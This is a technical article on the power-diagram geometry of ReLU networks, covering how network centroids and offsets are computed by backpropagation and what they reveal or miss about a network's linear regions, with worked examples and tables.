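Finding the region that contains x takes little computation because the power splits into separate terms for each unit, as in the proof of the theorem. The power of x with respect to pattern q is ‖x‖² minus twice the sum of uₖ(x) over the units that are on. It is smallest when the units that are on are those with positive uₖ(x), so each unit can be decided separately. K inner products are therefore enough to find the site with the smallest power among 2ᴷ sites. For units with R pieces, Balestriero, Cosentino and their co-authors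 report that the computation is proportional to K × R × D, where D is the number of inputs, compared with about Rᴷ × D for an arbitrary power diagram with as many sites.

The speed depends on the sites being tightly constrained. All 2¹⁰⁰ centroids and their offsets in this example come from 10,100 weights and biases, so the sites cannot be placed independently, and changing one unit's weights moves the centroids of half of all patterns.

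Balestriero and colleagues describe the computation needed to find an input's region as logarithmic in the number of regions. This is accurate if one counts patterns, since log₂ 2ᴷ = K. It is also accurate for cells when the weight vectors are linearly independent, because every pattern then has a cell, but this requires at least as many input dimensions as units. With few input dimensions, the description overstates how efficient the lookup is. For example, 20 units on a two-dimensional input make at most 211 cells, and log₂ 211 is about 8, but the layer still computes all 20 inner products.

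## How depth subdivides the regions, and how to compute a region's centroid

The second layer's power diagram lies in the space of the first layer's outputs, so we have to trace its walls back to the network's input space. This is easy within a single linear region of the first layer, because the first layer is one affine map there. Each region has a different affine map, so each gets its own power diagram, which applies only inside that region.

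### Pulling a power diagram back through an affine map

Consider a region on which layers 1 to ℓ − 1 together compute z = Jx + b, where z is the input to layer ℓ. For each of its activation patterns q, layer ℓ has a layer centroid μ_q and a sum of biases s_q, and the pattern at z is the one with the largest value of μ_q·z + s_q. Substituting for z gives

μ_q·(Jx + b) + s_q = (Jᵀμ_q)·x + (μ_q·b + s_q)

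Here Jᵀ is the transpose of J, and Jᵀμ_q is the sum of J's rows weighted by the entries of μ_q. The right-hand side is an affine function of x. Inside the region, then, layer ℓ picks the largest of several affine functions of the network's input, and the rule for such maxima gives every pattern a site and an offset in the input space:

centroid = Jᵀμ_q

offset = ‖Jᵀμ_q‖² + 2μ_q·b + 2s_q

The first layer divides the input space into a power diagram, the second layer divides each of those regions with another power diagram, and so on. Balestriero and colleagues call the result a power-diagram subdivision. Flat boundaries cut a convex region into convex pieces, so the regions of a network of any depth are convex polytopes.

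A figure in the preprint by Balestriero and colleagues shows the procedure for a network with two inputs, three units in the first layer and eight in the second. The first layer makes four regions. For each region, the figure shows the second layer's power diagram over the whole plane, then the part of it that lies inside the region. It then shows the four parts fitted together.

### A fourth unit on top of the example layer

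Add a second layer to the example, consisting of one ReLU unit with weights (1, 1, −2) and bias −0.25. Its input is

v = z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃ − 0.25

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the outputs of units 1 to 3. This fourth unit has two patterns, on and off. The off pattern has its site at the origin with offset 0 in every region.

In the triangle (1,1,0), the first layer's Jacobian has rows (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), and its intercept is zero. The "on" site is therefore 1·(1,0) + 1·(0,1) − 2·(0,0) = (1,1), and its offset is 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The wall between this site and the site (0,0), which has offset 0, satisfies 2(x₁ + x₂) = 2 − 1.5, so x₁ + x₂ = 0.25. Setting v to zero in the triangle gives the same line.

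The triangle also shows that the plus signs in the deep offset formula above are correct. The conference version of the 2019 paper has these plus signs, but the preprint has minus signs on all three terms, although it subtracts offsets in its definition of a power diagram and uses plus signs in its single-layer formula. With minus signs, the "on" site in the triangle would have offset −1.5 and the wall would be at x₁ + x₂ = 1.75, outside the triangle. The fourth unit would then never switch inside the triangle, but it does, since v is −0.25 at the corner (0,0) and 0.25 at (0.2, 0.3). The minus signs come from the preprint's other sign convention, which adds the offset to the squared distance.

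The table gives the same calculation for all seven regions.

| First-layer region | "On" centroid | "On" offset | Where the fourth unit is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (0,0) | −0.5 | nowhere |
| (1,0,0) | (1,0) | 0.5 | x₁ > 0.25 |
| (0,1,0) | (0,1) | 0.5 | x₂ > 0.25 |
| (1,1,0) | (1,1) | 1.5 | x₁ + x₂ > 0.25 |
| (1,0,1) | (−1,−2) | 8.5 | x₁ + 2x₂ < 1.75 |
| (0,1,1) | (−2,−1) | 8.5 | 2x₁ + x₂ < 1.75 |
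| (1,1,1) | (−1,−1) | 5.5 | x₁ + x₂ < 1.75 |

The fourth unit's wall consists of two separate bent lines. One runs up through the region (1,0,0) along x₁ = 0.25. At (0.25, 0), unit 2 turns on and the line bends by 45 degrees, crossing the triangle along x₁ + x₂ = 0.25. At (0, 0.25) it bends by another 45 degrees and runs left along x₂ = 0.25.

The other line crosses the region (1,1,1) along x₁ + x₂ = 1.75. At (1.75, 0), unit 2 turns off, and the line bends by about 18 degrees into the region (1,0,1), where it follows x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.75. Its other end bends symmetrically into (0,1,1). The fourth unit is on between the two lines.

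The wall cuts six of the seven regions in two, making 13 in total. Four units in a single layer can cut the plane into at most 11.

Each diagram is valid only in its own region. If the triangle's diagram were extended over the whole plane, the input (2,2) would fall on the "on" side of x₁ + x₂ = 0.25. But (2,2) lies in the region (1,1,1), where v = −2.25 and the fourth unit is off.

No later layer can divide the region (0,0,0). All three first-layer units are off there, so J is zero and every later site is at the origin. Sites at the same point have no wall between them, so one pattern covers the whole region. In the region (1,0,0), only unit 1 is on, so every later site lies on the x₁-axis and every later wall is vertical. In general, the walls that later layers add to a region are perpendicular to combinations of the rows of J, so a region where few first-layer units are on can be cut in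 only a few directions.

### How sharply a deep wall folds

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, call the wall of a unit in a later layer a "bent hyperplane." They draw a network of the same size as the example, with three units in the first layer and one in the second. In their drawing, the fourth unit's wall also crosses six of the seven regions, but it closes into a ring.

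A bent hyperplane that reaches the border of a region must continue on the other side. For example, where the fourth unit's wall meets the line x₂ = 0, v is negative on one side of the meeting point and positive on the other. Because v is continuous, it has the same signs just across the line, so the wall continues there.

In each region, the wall is perpendicular to the unit's "on" centroid α, which is the unit's weight vector pulled back through J. When the wall crosses the line where first-layer unit k turns on, J gains the row wₖ and α gains vₖwₖ, where vₖ is the later unit's weight on unit k. In both parts of the example, crossing x₂ = 0 upwards adds (0,1) to α. This changes (1,0) to (1,1), a rotation of 45 degrees, but it changes the longer vector (−1,−2) to (−1,−1), a rotation of about 18 degrees.

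Balestriero and colleagues give the angle θ between the wall's directions in two neighbouring regions r and r′ as

cos θ = |α_r·α_r′| / (‖α_r‖ ‖α_r′‖)

They apply the formula to classifiers with two classes. The decision boundary of such a network is the bent hyperplane where its single output is zero, so the formula measures how sharply the boundary bends. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the angles unchanged, so the size of a network's gradient is a poor indicator of how curved its decision boundary is.

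Because the formula takes an absolute value, it can give the same angle for a gentle fold and a very sharp one. Suppose the fourth unit has bias −1.25 instead of −0.25. Its wall then no longer enters the triangle or the region (1,1,1). In the lower right of the plane, it runs up along x₁ = 1.25 and, at (1.25, −0.25), meets the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where unit 3 turns on. There α changes from (1,0) to (−1,−2), so the wall turns by about 117 degrees and doubles back, enclosing a narrow wedge. The formula gives 63 degrees, the angle inside the wedge. Biases do not affect the angle between two given patterns, but they determine which patterns the wall passes through, so the preprint's remark that they are irrelevant to the curvature is only partly right.

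When the first layer's weight vectors are orthogonal, the angle depends on how many units are on. The squared length of α is then a sum with one positive term for each unit that is on, so α is short where few units are on, and adding another vector turns it further. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that decision boundaries bend most where few ReLUs are on. The preprint's closed formula for this case omits some squares and a square root. For weight vectors (1,0) and (0,1) with output weights 1, it gives a fold of 60 degrees instead of the correct 45. Without orthogonality, the terms can cancel. In the example, α is as long in the triangle, where two first-layer units are on, as in region (1,1,1), where all three are.

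Absolute-value units with orthogonal weights behave differently. Each unit contributes ±vₖwₖ to α in every region, so the length of α never changes and the fold at a given unit's wall is the same everywhere. With units |x₁| and |x₂| and output weights 1, the wall |x₁| + |x₂| = 0.25 is a square standing on one corner, and all four folds are right angles.

Despite this folding, regions have few neighbours on average. Gaines and Bi prove that for almost all choices of weights, this average is at most 2d, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. Their proof removes one unit at a time, starting from the last layer, and counts how many regions and pieces of wall disappear. In the example, adding the fourth unit raises the number of regions from 7 to 13 and the number of wall pieces from 9 to 19. Each piece separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours rises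 from 18/7, about 2.6, to 38/13, about 2.9, which is below the bound of 4 for two inputs.

### One backward pass per centroid

Listing the regions of a trained network is out of the question, and a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, asked how large a network the method could handle if one wanted every centroid. For a single input, however, there is no need to know any other region. A layer centroid is the sum of the rows of that layer's Jacobian, which one can write as the transposed Jacobian times a vector of ones. By the chain rule, multiplying by the earlier layers' transposed Jacobian gives

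μ = Jᵀ1

where J is now the Jacobian of the whole map from the input up to and including layer ℓ, and 1 is a vector of ones. For the last layer, μ is the network centroid. In other words, the centroid is the gradient of the summed outputs with respect to the input. Deep-learning software computes such gradients by backpropagation, the same procedure that computes the gradients for training.

At the input (2, −0.5), for example, the first layer's output is (2, 0, 0.5) and the fourth unit's output is 0.75. The backward pass starts with a 1 at the output and multiplies it by the fourth unit's weights, which gives (1, 1, −2). Unit 2 is off, so its entry becomes zero, leaving (1, 0, −2). Multiplying by the first layer's weight vectors gives 1·(1,0) − 2·(1,1) = (−1,−2), as in the table.

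The offset takes one more line. The single-layer formula, ‖μ‖² plus twice the sum of the intercept's entries, also holds at any depth, as Walker and colleagues prove in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. Since the intercept is f(x) − Jx, the sum of its entries is the sum of the outputs minus μ·x, and so

τ = ‖μ‖² + 2(sum of the outputs at x − μ·x)

At (2, −0.5) this is 5 + 2(0.75 + 1) = 8.5, which agrees with the table. One forward pass and one backward pass are therefore enough for both quantities. (The conference paper's own formula for this step has a slip in an index: it uses the output of layer ℓ where it needs the output of layer ℓ − 1.)

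A centroid takes one backward pass to compute, while a full Jacobian takes one per output, or 1,000 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. For this reason, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, use centroids as a summary of the Jacobian that takes less computation. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker and colleagues apply the same identity to parts of a network, such as a single block of layers. Extracting centroids from the vision model DINO took them 8.7 seconds, against 7.8 seconds for the ordinary intermediate outputs. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B it took 2,329 seconds against 470, about five times as long, so their general estimate of 10 to 15 per cent extra does not hold for every model.

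The method gives one centroid per input, but inputs in the same region share a centroid. Balestriero and colleagues report in the preprint that none of their standard-sized networks had more than one image in any region at any stage of training. For these networks, computing the centroids of a dataset therefore samples one region per image, a tiny fraction of all the regions.

### Centroids move away from the input with depth

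Balestriero and colleagues' 2019 paper shows what these centroids look like for two image classifiers, a plain convolutional network and a ResNet (a network with residual layers). Both classify CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Balestriero and colleagues took a photograph of a horse and computed the centroid of its region after the first layer, after the first two, and so on up to nine, before and after training.

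The centroids have as many entries as the photograph has pixels, so they can be displayed as images. The early centroids resemble the horse and the later ones do not, and the change is stronger in the trained networks. Balestriero and colleagues explain that the offsets begin to dominate and push the centroids out of the regions that contain the horse. One NeurIPS reviewer found this "somewhat counter intuitive" and took it as a hint that centroids do not behave in a simple, comprehensible way.

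The result is less strange given that even a single layer's centroids can lie outside their regions, as the triangle's does. In k-means clustering, each centre is the average of its cluster, so smaller clusters have centres closer to their members. Here the regions also shrink with depth, but the centroid is a gradient, so it need not get closer to the inputs in its region.

The formula for the offset shows how the two are related. Rearranging it gives

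τ = ‖x − μ‖² − ‖x‖² + 2(sum of the outputs at x)

For a given image, a centroid that lies further away must have a larger offset, unless the summed output falls enough to compensate. Saying that large offsets push the centroids away therefore restates the drift without explaining it.

In the example network, the drift seems to come from later layers reweighting the first layer's weight vectors. At the input (2, −0.5), the first layer's centroid is (2, 1), which is 1.5 from the input. After the second layer, the centroid is (−1, −2), which is about 3.4 from the input and points in nearly the opposite direction from the first centroid. The first layer adds up the weight vectors of its active units, each with coefficient 1. The second layer gives these vectors new coefficients, some of them negative, and each further layer changes the coefficients again.

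The distance between a region and its centroid also depends on the scale of the weights and biases. Doubling the fourth unit's weights and bias leaves its wall in place but moves the "on" site in the triangle from (1,1) to (2,2) and raises its offset from 1.5 to 7. A centroid can thus move further from its region while the region stays the same. A measure that ignores length, such as the angle between the input and its centroid, avoids this problem. The horse pictures, however, give only a visual impression for one photograph, and the paper does not report how large the drift is over the dataset.

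### Smooth activation functions

Many current networks do not use ReLUs. *Universal Smoothness via Bernstein Polynomials* (2026) describes GELU and variants of Swish as the prevailing activation functions in large vision and language models. Both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) writes this family of functions as u·ψ(u), where ψ is smooth, bounded and never decreases. A ReLU has the same form, but its ψ jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, and that jump creates a wall. A smooth ψ creates no wall, so the network has no region on which it is exactly affine.

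Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, keep the sites and offsets but make the choice between them a matter of probability. They imagine that a unit's input x came about by picking one of the unit's affine pieces r at random and adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to its slope vector aᵣ. If the chance of picking piece r is proportional to exp(‖aᵣ‖²/2 + βᵣ), Bayes' rule makes the probability that x came from piece r proportional to

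exp(aᵣ·x + βᵣ)

Before x is observed, the probability of picking piece r is proportional to exp(½ × the offset of its site), so a larger offset makes the piece more likely. Given x, the probability of piece r is proportional to exp(−½ × the power of x with respect to site r). The power-diagram cell of a site is therefore the set of inputs for which its piece is the most probable.

A ReLU unit is on with probability s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), the sigmoid function. Averaging its two pieces, u and 0, weighted by their probabilities, gives s(u)·u, which is the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU), the standard form of Swish. At the input (2,1), unit 3 of the example has u = 2, and the powers of its two sites are 1 and 5. The unit is on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, so the SiLU outputs about 1.76 where the ReLU outputs 2.

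Balestriero and Baraniuk add a parameter β between 0 and 1 that sets how sharp the choice between the ReLU's two pieces is. It turns the ReLU into s(ηu)·u with η = β/(1 − β), which is the general form of Swish. This is the SiLU at β = ½, and it approaches the ReLU as β approaches 1. As β approaches 0, both pieces become equally likely and the unit becomes linear. GELU uses a slightly different curve for ψ but is close to Swish with η = 1.7 (β ≈ 0.63).

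For a whole layer, Balestriero and Baraniuk also assume that the units pick their pieces independently before the input is known. They prove that the units' choices are then independent given the input if the weight vectors are orthogonal. The orthogonality condition comes from the products 2a·a′ that appear when one merges the offsets of two units. These products cancel if the prior probability of each pattern is instead proportional to exp(τ_q/2), using the layer's own offsets. The probability of a pattern given the input is then the product of the units' separate probabilities for any weights.

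They tested the orthogonality idea by training a convolutional network with a penalty for non-orthogonal weights. Accuracy rose on all three image datasets they tried, for example from 80.3 to 84.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 at one learning rate. This supports orthogonal weights as a training method, but orthogonality could help for many reasons, and they did not test whether the probabilities describe anything in the network.

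The soft picture approaches the hard one as the units' inputs grow in magnitude, so a smooth network can be nearly piecewise affine or far from it, depending on its weights. At the middle of the example's triangle, (⅓, ⅓), the three units have inputs ⅓, ⅓ and −⅓. With SiLUs, (1,1,0) is the most probable of the eight patterns, but its probability is only about 0.20. Making all weights and biases ten times as large would raise this probability to 0.90 without moving the walls of the ReLU layer.

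### What a centroid means without regions

The same backward pass computes the sum of the Jacobian's rows for any differentiable network. In a ReLU network, this sum is the centroid shared by all inputs in a region. In a smooth network, it generally changes from one input to the next, so it doesn't describe a region. The offset formula still returns a number, but that number doesn't help define a cell.

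Nor is the row sum the average of the sites that the soft account would suggest. For a SiLU unit with weights w, the average of the "on" site w and the "off" site at the origin is s(u)·w. The gradient contains a second term, because the probability itself changes with the input:

(s(u) + u·s(u)(1 − s(u)))·w

At u = 2 the average is 0.88w but the gradient is 1.09w, which lies beyond the "on" site. At strongly negative u the gradient points slightly in the opposite direction, reaching about −0.1w at most. For softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), another smooth version of the ReLU, the gradient does equal the average, s(u)·w.

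Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, use both functions to change networks after training. They replace each ReLU with the mean of a Swish, which lies below the ReLU, and a softplus, which lies above it, so the two errors partly cancel. A single β controls how rounded all the corners are. They state that the network becomes linear at β = 0, but this is true only of the Swish half of their formula. When they transferred a ResNet-18 to seventeen other image datasets, accuracy rose by a relative 2.57 per cent on average with β between 0.5 and 1, though they chose β by its performance on the test set, which biases such gains upwards. Their results show that a trained network can still work, and sometimes work better, after its corners are rounded, but they did not examine the networks' centroids.

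In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker and colleagues trained a ReLU network to tell whether a point in the plane lies inside a star-shaped polygon, then replaced its ReLUs with GELUs. The arrangement of the centroids hardly changed. They also trained a network with GELUs and swapped in ReLUs so that they could draw its regions, and the walls between regions lined up along the edges of the star. The two cases suggest that for such networks the ReLU picture is a fair guide to the smooth one, but both networks have only two inputs and the comparison is by eye.

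Transformers depart further from the ReLU case because their attention layers compute products. The gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), which changes at the same rate everywhere, so the plane has no areas where the function is nearly affine separated by narrow strips where it bends. Walker and colleagues describe transformers as approximately piecewise affine, partly on the grounds that any differentiable function is close to an affine one near a given point. That property is enough to define a centroid at each input, but x₁x₂ has it too, so it does not show that a transformer's input space divides into anything like regions.

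## What centroids reveal about the network's function and what they leave out

The network centroid at an input is the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs with respect to that input, so it depends only on the function the network computes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same network centroids, even if their weights or numbers of layers differ. In a ReLU network, all inputs in a region have the same network centroid, but inputs in different regions can have the same one too.

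Layer centroids do not have this property. Multiplying the weights and bias of a ReLU unit by a positive number, and dividing the weights on its output by the same number, leaves the function unchanged but moves the layer centroids. Take the example layer and add a linear output with weights (1, 1, −2), the weights of the earlier fourth unit without its bias or its ReLU:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

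Suppose we double unit 3's weights and bias to (2,2) and −2 and halve its output weight to −1. The layer centroid of the region (1,0,1) moves from (2,1) to (3,2), and its offset rises from 3 to 9. The walls don't move, and the region's network centroid stays at (−1,−2). Because the layer centroid changes direction as well as length, dividing each layer centroid by its length does not undo the change.

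The same dependence affects centroids of parts of a network, which Walker and colleagues use in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. When a part ends at a hidden layer, its centroid adds up hidden units whose relative scales are arbitrary.

### When centroids and offsets rebuild the partition

In *GrokAlign*, Walker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that centroids and offsets parametrise the arrangement of a network's linear regions. Their 2026 paper on sparse data adds a caveat. For a deep network, Walker and colleagues now say, these quantities "do not reconstruct the partition" through the rule that assigns each input to the site with the smallest power. (The appendix of the same paper still words the theorem for deep networks as if there were a single power diagram.)

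The network f above is an example of the failure. The table applies the rule to the input (0.2, 0.3), where units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off.

| Region | Network centroid | Offset | Power of (0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0.13 |
| (1,0,0) | (1,0) | 1 | −0.27 |
| (0,1,0) | (0,1) | 1 | −0.47 |
| (1,1,0) | (1,1) | 2 | −0.87 |
| (1,0,1) | (−1,−2) | 9 | −2.27 |
| (0,1,1) | (−2,−1) | 9 | −2.47 |
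| (1,1,1) | (−1,−1) | 6 | −2.87 |

The site for (1,1,1) has the smallest power, but the input lies in (1,1,0). Comparing sites across regions gives the wrong answer here because the seven sites in the table belong to seven different diagrams.

The exact condition for one global rule to work follows from the definitions by a short derivation, not from a published theorem. F equals an affine function Fᵣ on each region r. As in a single layer, the rule assigns x to the region whose affine function is largest at x.

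- If the rule is right everywhere, F is the maximum of the functions Fᵣ, so F is convex. No two regions can share an affine function either, because their sites would tie at every input.
- Conversely, if F is convex, each Fᵣ is tangent to its graph and never rises above it. The region that contains x then attains the maximum. Another region could tie with it at an interior point only by having the same affine function.

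So the rule rebuilds the partition exactly when the summed output is convex and no two regions share an affine piece.

For networks with one hidden layer, the first half of the condition is easy to check. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a network with one output is convex exactly when none of its output weights is negative, provided that every unit has a nonzero weight vector and no two units switch at the same hyperplane. With several outputs, the relevant number for unit k is v̄ₖ, the sum of its weights to all the outputs. The global rule then works exactly when every v̄ₖ is positive.

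Maximising over patterns puts each unit in the state that makes its contribution v̄ₖuₖ(x) larger, which is the wrong state when v̄ₖ is negative. In the example, this flips unit 3, so the rule swaps the triangle with the region (1,1,1), and (1,0,0) with (1,0,1). In the region (0,0,0), flipping unit 3 would give (0,0,1), which no input produces, so the rule gives (1,0,1) or (0,1,1), depending on which coordinate is larger. Except on the walls, the rule assigns every input to the wrong region.

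Deep networks can be convex even with negative weights. Gagneux and colleagues give the example

ReLU(−ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1) + ReLU(2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5)

The first-layer unit that computes ReLU(x₁) has weight −1 to one second-layer unit and 2 to the other. The function would bend downwards at x₁ = 0 if only the second-layer unit with weight −1 were on there, but that unit is on only when x₂ > 1, and the other is already on when x₂ > 0.5. This network still fails the second half of the condition, because both second-layer units are off near the origin, so several regions share the function 0 and the rule merges them. This is usual for a convex piecewise-affine function. *Variational Principles for Minkowski Type Problems* (2013) describes the cells of such a function's power diagram as the largest convex sets on which the function is affine.

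### A different set of sites always works

The partition of a deep network may not be a power diagram. Every power diagram is the projection of a convex folded surface, but *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) shows a division of a polygon into convex cells that is not the projection of any such surface.

The partition of a fully connected ReLU network, however, is always a power diagram. This too is a derivation from the definitions. Let

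H(x) = C₁ · (sum of the first layer's outputs) + C₂ · (sum of the second layer's outputs) + …

with positive constants, each much larger than the next. At a unit's wall, the unit's own output bends upwards, and the earlier layers do not bend at all. Later layers may bend downwards there, but with large enough gaps between the constants they cannot cancel the upward bend. H therefore bends upwards at every wall. Gagneux and colleagues prove that checking each wall separately is enough to establish convexity, so H is convex, and because it bends at every wall, each region has its own affine piece. The gradients of H, with offsets computed in the usual way, are sites that rebuild the whole partition under one global rule.

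For the two-layer network with 13 regions, H can be 3(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) plus the fourth unit's output. The factor 3 is large enough because the most negative weight into the fourth unit is −2. At the input (0.2, 0.3), units 1, 2 and 4 are on. The new site for this pattern is 3·(1,1) + (1,1) = (4,4), with offset 31.5. The input's power with respect to this site is −3.37, which is the smallest. The next smallest is −2.87, for the neighbouring region where the fourth unit is off.

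These sites are gradients of hidden units, so rescaling the weights changes them. Some dependence on the weights is unavoidable, because networks that compute the same function can have different partitions. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(5 − x) + 5 both equal x, but the first has its wall at 0 and the second at 5. The network centroid is 1 everywhere for both, and no quantity that depends only on the function could locate the wall in each.

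### Walls that cancel in the sum

With several outputs, a wall can disappear from the centroid even though the function bends there. Give the example layer two linear outputs with weights (1,1,1) and (1,1,−1):

f₁ = z₁ + z₂ + z₃ and f₂ = z₁ + z₂ − z₃

When unit 3 turns on, f₁ bends up and f₂ bends down by the same amount, so their sum, 2z₁ + 2z₂, does not bend.

| Region | Rows of the Jacobian | Intercept | Network centroid | Offset |
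|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | (1,1) and (1,1) | (0, 0) | (2,2) | 8 |
| (1,1,1) | (2,2) and (0,0) | (−1, 1) | (2,2) | 8 |

The Jacobian and the intercept change across the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, but the centroid and offset do not. The summed output is convex, so the global rule still divides the plane into four quadrants, but it omits unit 3's boundary.

In a network with one hidden layer, the wall of unit k disappears when v̄ₖ = 0. Arbitrary weights cancel exactly only by coincidence, but training can make cancellation more likely. In a classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, the loss gradients with respect to the outputs sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes v̄ₖ. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, then pulls v̄ₖ towards zero.

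### The softmax ignores what the centroid measures

Most classifiers pass their outputs, called logits, through the softmax function, which gives class c, with logit f_c, the probability exp(f_c) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. But with C classes, the centroid moves by C times the gradient of g.

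*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) made this observation about the gradients of single logits. Researchers often display these gradients as saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which a class score is most sensitive. Since g can be any function, it can change the gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. A small change to the network made the logits depend strongly on one corner of its final pooling layer. This radically changed the heatmap from a popular attribution method but left the network's probabilities the same.

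A network centroid is the sum of all the classes' saliency maps, as Balestriero and colleagues note. It is therefore the gradient of the summed logits, which equals C times the gradient of the mean logit, where C is the number of classes. The softmax discards the mean logit, since the probabilities depend only on how the logits differ from their mean, so the centroid depends only on the part of the logits that doesn't affect the probabilities. Subtracting the mean logit from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the centroid zero at every input.

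The network with the hidden wall is an extreme case. Used as a two-class classifier, it gives class 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−2z₃)), which depends only on unit 3. This probability is 0.5 at (0.2, 0.3) and about 0.98 at (2,1), but the centroid is (2,2) at both points. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker and colleagues score a unit by how far the centroid moves when they alter it. Silencing unit 3 would not move the centroid of the whole classifier, so the unit would score zero, although both class probabilities would become 0.5 everywhere.

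When the question is about classes, a simple remedy is to take the gradient of a difference between logits, which cancels any shift common to both. The gradient of f₁ − f₂ is (0,0) where unit 3 is off and (2,2) where it is on. The shift is also harmless when the loss applies directly to the outputs, as squared error does, because adding g would then change the loss.

Centroids of trained softmax classifiers often resemble the input image, which is puzzling if they are so unconstrained. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation for the gradients of single logits. Each logit can be read as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of its class, and the network may learn something close to the true density without being trained to. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a penalty that pushes the logits towards the data's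 density. The gradients became more structured and explained the predictions better, while pushing the logits away from that density had the opposite effect. The penalty reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent. On this reading, the network centroid adds up the directions that would make an image more typical of each class, so it can look like the image without indicating the class.

### What the offset adds, and what a sum of rows loses

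Together, the centroid and the offset determine the sum of the intercept's entries. For a network with a single output, they therefore determine the whole local affine map, while the centroid alone gives only its slope. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) rises from 0 to 1, stays flat until x = 2 and then rises again. Its centroids from left to right are 0, 1, 0 and 1, but its offsets are 0, 1, 2 and −1, so the offsets distinguish regions that have the same slope. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* uses only the centroids, and Walker and colleagues list the offsets as future work.

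Unlike the centroid, the offset depends on the choice of origin in input space. Suppose we subtract a fixed vector t from every input, as practitioners do when they subtract the average image from a dataset, and adjust the biases to compensate. This leaves each centroid μ unchanged but adds 2μ·t to its offset.

With several outputs, different Jacobians can have rows with the same sum. The identity map, which returns (x₁, x₂) unchanged, has rows (1,0) and (0,1), and the map that returns (x₁ + x₂, 0) has rows (1,1) and (0,0). Both have centroid (1,1) and offset 2, but the first loses no information and the second collapses the plane onto a line. At the input (1,1), their centroid is parallel to the input, so both maps are centroid-aligned there. The identity map is not normal-aligned there, because its rows are not multiples of (1,1). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 3,072 inputs and ten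 outputs, the Jacobians that share a given centroid form a space of 9 × 3,072 = 27,648 dimensions.

Even the full affine map does not identify the input. The inputs (0.2, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1) both lie in the triangle and share the centroid (1,1), but the network with output weights (1,1,−2) outputs 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second. A centroid describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, and the output also depends on where the input lies within the region.

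### Differences between centroids measure bending

Comparing the centroids of two inputs shows how much the network bends between them. In a network with one hidden layer, the network centroid at x is the sum of v̄ₖwₖ over the units that are on. If qₖ(x) is 1 when unit k is on at x and 0 otherwise, subtracting gives

μ(x) − μ(y) = the sum over all units of v̄ₖ · (qₖ(x) − qₖ(y)) · wₖ

Only units whose state differs between x and y contribute. For a single unit and a single output, this is the change in gradient that Gagneux and colleagues use in their proof. Summing over the units gives the general formula. In the network with output weights (1,1,−2), the centroids at (2,1) and (0.2, 0.3) differ by (−2,−2), which is −2 times the weight vector of unit 3, the only unit that switches.

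The centroids also show which way the summed output bends. If the centroid difference has a negative inner product with the step between two inputs, the output bends downwards on balance. Here the step from (0.2, 0.3) to (2, 1) is (1.8, 0.7), and its inner product with the centroid difference is −5, so the bend is downwards on balance.

Bends can cancel over long distances. The tent network has centroid 0 at both x = −1 and x = 3, although its graph bends by 1, −2 and 1 in between. Cancellation is less of a problem for nearby inputs, which have few walls between them. A natural measure of local bending is therefore the average distance between the centroid at x and the centroids at random points within a small radius r of x. At (0.2, 0.3) with r = 0.1, the measure is zero because the nearest wall is 0.2 away. At (0.45, 0.45) with the same r, about 9 per cent of the disc lies across unit 3's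 wall, where the centroid differs by a vector of length 2.83, so the average is about 0.26.

This measure differs from local complexity, the density of walls near an input, because it weights each wall by the size of its bend. A unit with a tiny output weight adds a wall to the count but hardly moves the centroid. The weighting is useful for measuring how much the function changes, but the measure also misses whatever the sum misses. For example, the hidden wall of the two-output network adds nothing to the centroid spread, although it counts fully towards local complexity.

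In a deeper network, the change in the centroid at a wall is still perpendicular to the wall, but the size of the change varies along the wall. For a first-layer unit, the factor v̄ₖ becomes the product of the weights along each active path from the unit to the outputs, summed over all such paths. In the convex example from Gagneux and colleagues, crossing x₁ = 0 changes the centroid by a vector of length 0 where x₂ is below 0.5, 2 where x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, and 1 where x₂ is above 1.

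### Jacobians, activation patterns and region graphs

Other descriptions of a network keep more information but are harder to compute or compare. The table gives sizes for a fully connected ReLU network with 3,072 inputs, ten outputs and four hidden layers of 256 units.

| Description | Size | Computation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network centroid | 3,072 numbers | one forward and one backward pass | separate outputs, intercept, hidden walls |
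| Centroid and offset | 3,073 numbers | one forward and one backward pass | separate outputs, hidden walls |
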